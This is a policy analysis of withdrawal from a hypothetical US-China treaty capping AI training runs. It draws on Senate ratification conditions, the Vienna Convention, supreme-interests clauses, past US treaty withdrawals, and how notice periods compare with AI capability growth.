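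Most of these conditions concern only the American government, but the one on chemical samples also affects other countries. The president had to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory, although the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for testing at approved laboratories abroad. The condition therefore has much the same effect as a reservation. A similar condition on an AI treaty might forbid inspectors to take any data out of an American data centre, and China could then impose the same restriction.

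Several conditions deal with cheating. The president must report every year which countries of concern are complying, and brief two congressional committees at least four times a year. If he finds persuasive information that a country has committed a serious violation, he must ask for an inspection and seek a high-level meeting with that country. If the violation continues for a year, he must consult the Senate about a resolution supporting "continued adherence". The conditions do not specify how many votes this resolution needs or what happens if the Senate refuses to pass it.

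President Clinton made the certifications needed for ratification the day after the vote. He promised to carry out all 28 conditions, but "without prejudice to my Constitutional authorities" (White House, *To the Senate of the United States*, 1997). A president who thought a condition interfered with diplomacy could use that qualification to ignore it.

The requirement to submit amendments to the Senate would be especially important for an AI treaty, because governments would have to update it often. In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China can amend the agreement by consensus. If the Senate attached the chemical convention's condition, the American representative would have to withhold consent until two-thirds of the senators had approved the change.

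### A sample condition for an AI treaty

A majority of senators might approve an unverified cap on training runs only if they could reconsider it every year. They could write a condition like this:

> 1. On January 1 of each year, the President shall certify to the Senate that no other party exceeded the limit on training runs in the previous year, and shall state how confident the intelligence agencies are in that finding.
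> 2. If the President cannot certify this, the President shall, within 30 days, seek an explanation from the party concerned and report to the Senate on the danger.
> 3. If the Senate does not adopt a resolution of continued adherence within 90 days of the report, the President shall give notice of withdrawal.

Suppose China starts a prohibited training run on January 2, 2028, and American analysts become convinced of it only at the end of the year. The president therefore cannot certify compliance on January 1, 2029. The report reaches the Senate on January 31, and the 90 days end on May 1. If the treaty requires six months' notice, the United States leaves on November 1, 2029, 22 months after the violation began. A better condition would start the process as soon as the president had persuasive evidence, as the chemical convention's condition on violations does.

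It is harder to define "cannot certify". Without inspections, analysts can usually say only that they have seen no violation. If certification required certainty, an honest president might be unable to certify compliance in the first year, and the United States could leave a treaty that everyone was keeping. If a lack of evidence of cheating were enough, the president could truthfully certify compliance while a hidden programme continued. The wording therefore determines whether the United States stays or leaves when compliance is in doubt.

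If the resolution of continued adherence in the third paragraph needs a simple majority, 51 senators can keep the country in the treaty, but if it needs two-thirds, 34 senators can force the country out.

A president may also use certification for other purposes. A 2015 law required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was carrying out its nuclear agreement and that continued sanctions relief was justified. In October 2017, Trump refused to certify, despite the inspectors' favourable reports. Congress then had 60 days in which it could, but did not have to, restore sanctions by a fast procedure, and it took no action.

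Even a perfectly drafted condition would bind only the United States. A president who could not certify Chinese compliance would still need a right to withdraw under the treaty or international law.

### Leaving under the Vienna Convention

Article 54 allows a state to leave a treaty on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties agree. Under Article 56, a state cannot leave a treaty that has no provision on withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state leaving on either of those grounds must give at least twelve months' notice. When North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN secretary-general told it that it needed the consent of every other party because the treaty has no exit clause.

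Article 60 covers material breach, meaning an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state can end or suspend the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties can unanimously agree to expel the violator or end the treaty for everyone. A single party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, and a large secret training run under a cap on such runs fits that description well. Under Article 65, that party must first give the others three months to object, except in cases of "special urgency".

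Article 62 allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that this could apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. That argument looks weak because negotiators would surely have foreseen this possibility. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this rule to leave a dam treaty, partly because new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen. A government that claimed not to have foreseen rapid AI progress would face the same objection.

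The Senate tried to settle such an argument in advance in its chemical weapons resolution. It declared that the collapse of the Australia Group, in which exporting countries coordinate controls on dangerous chemicals, would be a fundamental change of circumstances. The president therefore knew the Senate's position, but the other parties to the treaty did not have to accept it.

### Supreme interests

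Arms treaties usually avoid these arguments with a supreme-interests clause. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain those events. The ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles, and the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, had similar clauses but required six months' notice.

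A state that wants to leave decides for itself whether its supreme interests are at stake, so the clause only requires it to give a public reason and then wait. North Korea avoided most of the wait. It gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day of the waiting period remained. Governments still disagree about whether the withdrawal was valid, as Finke points out, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

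The Council of Europe's AI convention is easier to leave. A party can give notice at any time without giving a reason, and its exit takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month notice period. If notice arrived on January 10, the party would leave on May 1.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, copies the supreme-interests clause but makes leaving much harder. A withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, supervised by the remaining parties. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still use sanctions, sabotage or military force to stop it from building superintelligence. The draft also mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China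 permanently shut down each other's chips.

These terms would suit a treaty with excellent inspections, but without inspections they could penalise the victim of cheating. If the United States discovered a secret Chinese programme and gave notice of withdrawal, it would have to disable its own chips while China kept its hidden ones. An American president would more likely suspend the treaty or ignore the rule than comply.

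### Three American withdrawals

President George W. Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and it left six months later. He withdrew because the treaty prohibited the defences he wanted against missiles from countries such as North Korea. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. Russia called the decision a mistake and, the day after the withdrawal took effect, announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

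The American withdrawal from the INF Treaty is the best example of a state leaving because of a violation. American intelligence later concluded that Russia had begun flight tests of a prohibited cruise missile in the late 2000s. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States depended on its own intelligence. The Obama administration publicly accused Russia in 2014, and Russia denied it. Trump gave notice on February 2, 2019, and the United States left on August 2, roughly a decade after the tests began and five years after the accusation. The notice period accounted for only six months of that delay.

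The United States suspended its obligations on the day it gave notice, instead of waiting out the six-month notice period. It tested a previously banned type of missile 16 days after leaving. Suspending obligations in this way can let the victim of a violation respond before the notice period ends, if it is willing to accuse the other side of a material breach.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members make unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory. The Trump administration complained that Russia restricted flights near Georgia and over Kaliningrad. It gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020, and the United States left that November. Russia left the following year. The withdrawals reduced the information that members could gather about one another's military activity.

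### Who decides for the United States

The Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but not how it leaves them. In December 1978, President Carter gave notice that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding who had the power to end treaties. Four justices considered this a political question for the president and Congress to resolve. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case premature because Congress as a whole had not challenged Carter. Presidents have continued to leave treaties on their own authority, and a federal judge dismissed a similar lawsuit over the ABM Treaty in 2002.

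Congress has tried to slow presidents' withdrawals from treaties. A law passed in December 2019 required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, but the administration did not wait. The Justice Department later argued that the requirement unconstitutionally interfered with the president's control of diplomacy. In 2023, Congress passed a stricter law, which no president has tested, prohibiting a president from leaving NATO without either the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress.

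The Senate could attach a similar requirement to an AI treaty, but China could not rely on it until a court had upheld it. A law implementing the cap might be a better guarantee, because it would still bind American companies after a president withdrew from the treaty. China's 1990 treaty law applies the same procedure to leaving a treaty as to concluding it, so the Standing Committee would formally have to approve withdrawal from a treaty it had ratified.

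### What a notice period means for AI

Negotiators chose these notice periods for weapons that took years to build. Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take to do them. If that length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*n*/*d*</sup> during a notice period of *n* months. If it doubles every four months and the notice period is six months, the factor is 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8. A developer whose system could do ten-hour tasks when a party gave notice would have one that could do 28-hour tasks when the party left.

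Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal from a cap on training runs. He imagines that a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips for a run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who had to give four months' notice could still leave in time to stay ahead. Four months would be shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied.

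| Agreement or proposal | Notice | Growth if task length doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | 1.7 times |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 3–4 months | 1.7–2 times |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | 2 times |
| ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| Outer Space Treaty and MIRI draft | 12 months | 8 times |

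This growth applies to a developer that ignores the limit or never accepted it. A party that keeps its promise during the notice period would progress more slowly, so the figures are a rough estimate of how far it could fall behind. Over the sample condition's 22 months, the growth factor would be about 45. These calculations assume the trend continues, and the ability to complete longer tasks does not translate directly into military power. But if McGuire is right that China is eight months behind, a few months of one-sided restraint would equal a large part of the American lead.

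Finke's reasoning also depends on members seeing the threat. Satellite images may reveal an unfinished data centre in a country outside the treaty, but a hidden programme inside a member country may already have been running for a year when the other members give notice of withdrawal.

### Whether easy exit makes an unverified treaty safer

Easy exit would make a treaty more attractive to a doubtful senator. Finke argues for preserving a way out because governments do not know how fast AI will develop or how much they would give up under a cap, and a government that cannot leave openly may cheat instead. Finke adds that opinions about AI may change faster than those about most other subjects. An exit clause also lets a country respond to visible dangers, such as a rival's refusal to join.

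Easy exit gives much less protection against secret cheating, because a party must detect a violation before it can leave in response. If a violation went unnoticed for 36 months in a treaty without verification, shortening the notice period from twelve months to three would reduce the time the victim stayed bound after the violation began from 48 months to 39, or by 19%. If inspectors found the violation in three months, the same change would reduce that time from 15 months to six, or by 60%. Easy exit therefore protects a party best when a treaty already has good verification, although legislators are most anxious to have it in treaties without verification.

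The ability to leave may even help a cheater, who could prepare in secret, give three months' notice, and then race openly with a head start. A longer notice period would give the other parties more time to react, though a state that had been cheating for a year might not respect it.

Easy withdrawal also makes the promise less valuable to everyone. If either country could leave in three months, American and Chinese companies would keep their teams, chips and plans ready to resume. Finke expects the same problem with a treaty that expires on a fixed date, since developers who thought it would lapse would spend its last months preparing to resume. This readiness would help an unverified treaty in one way, since a country that could restart quickly would have less to lose from a rival's breakout. But it would also leave both countries close to the race the treaty was supposed to prevent.

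On balance, a treaty without verification needs an easy exit more than a verified one does, even though the exit would help less. Few senators would accept a limit they could neither check nor quickly leave. Negotiators could set the notice period for withdrawal at three months, then lengthen it to twelve once inspectors had shown that they could find a hidden training run. The longer period would probably need another two-thirds vote in the US Senate, unless the Senate had approved both periods at the start.
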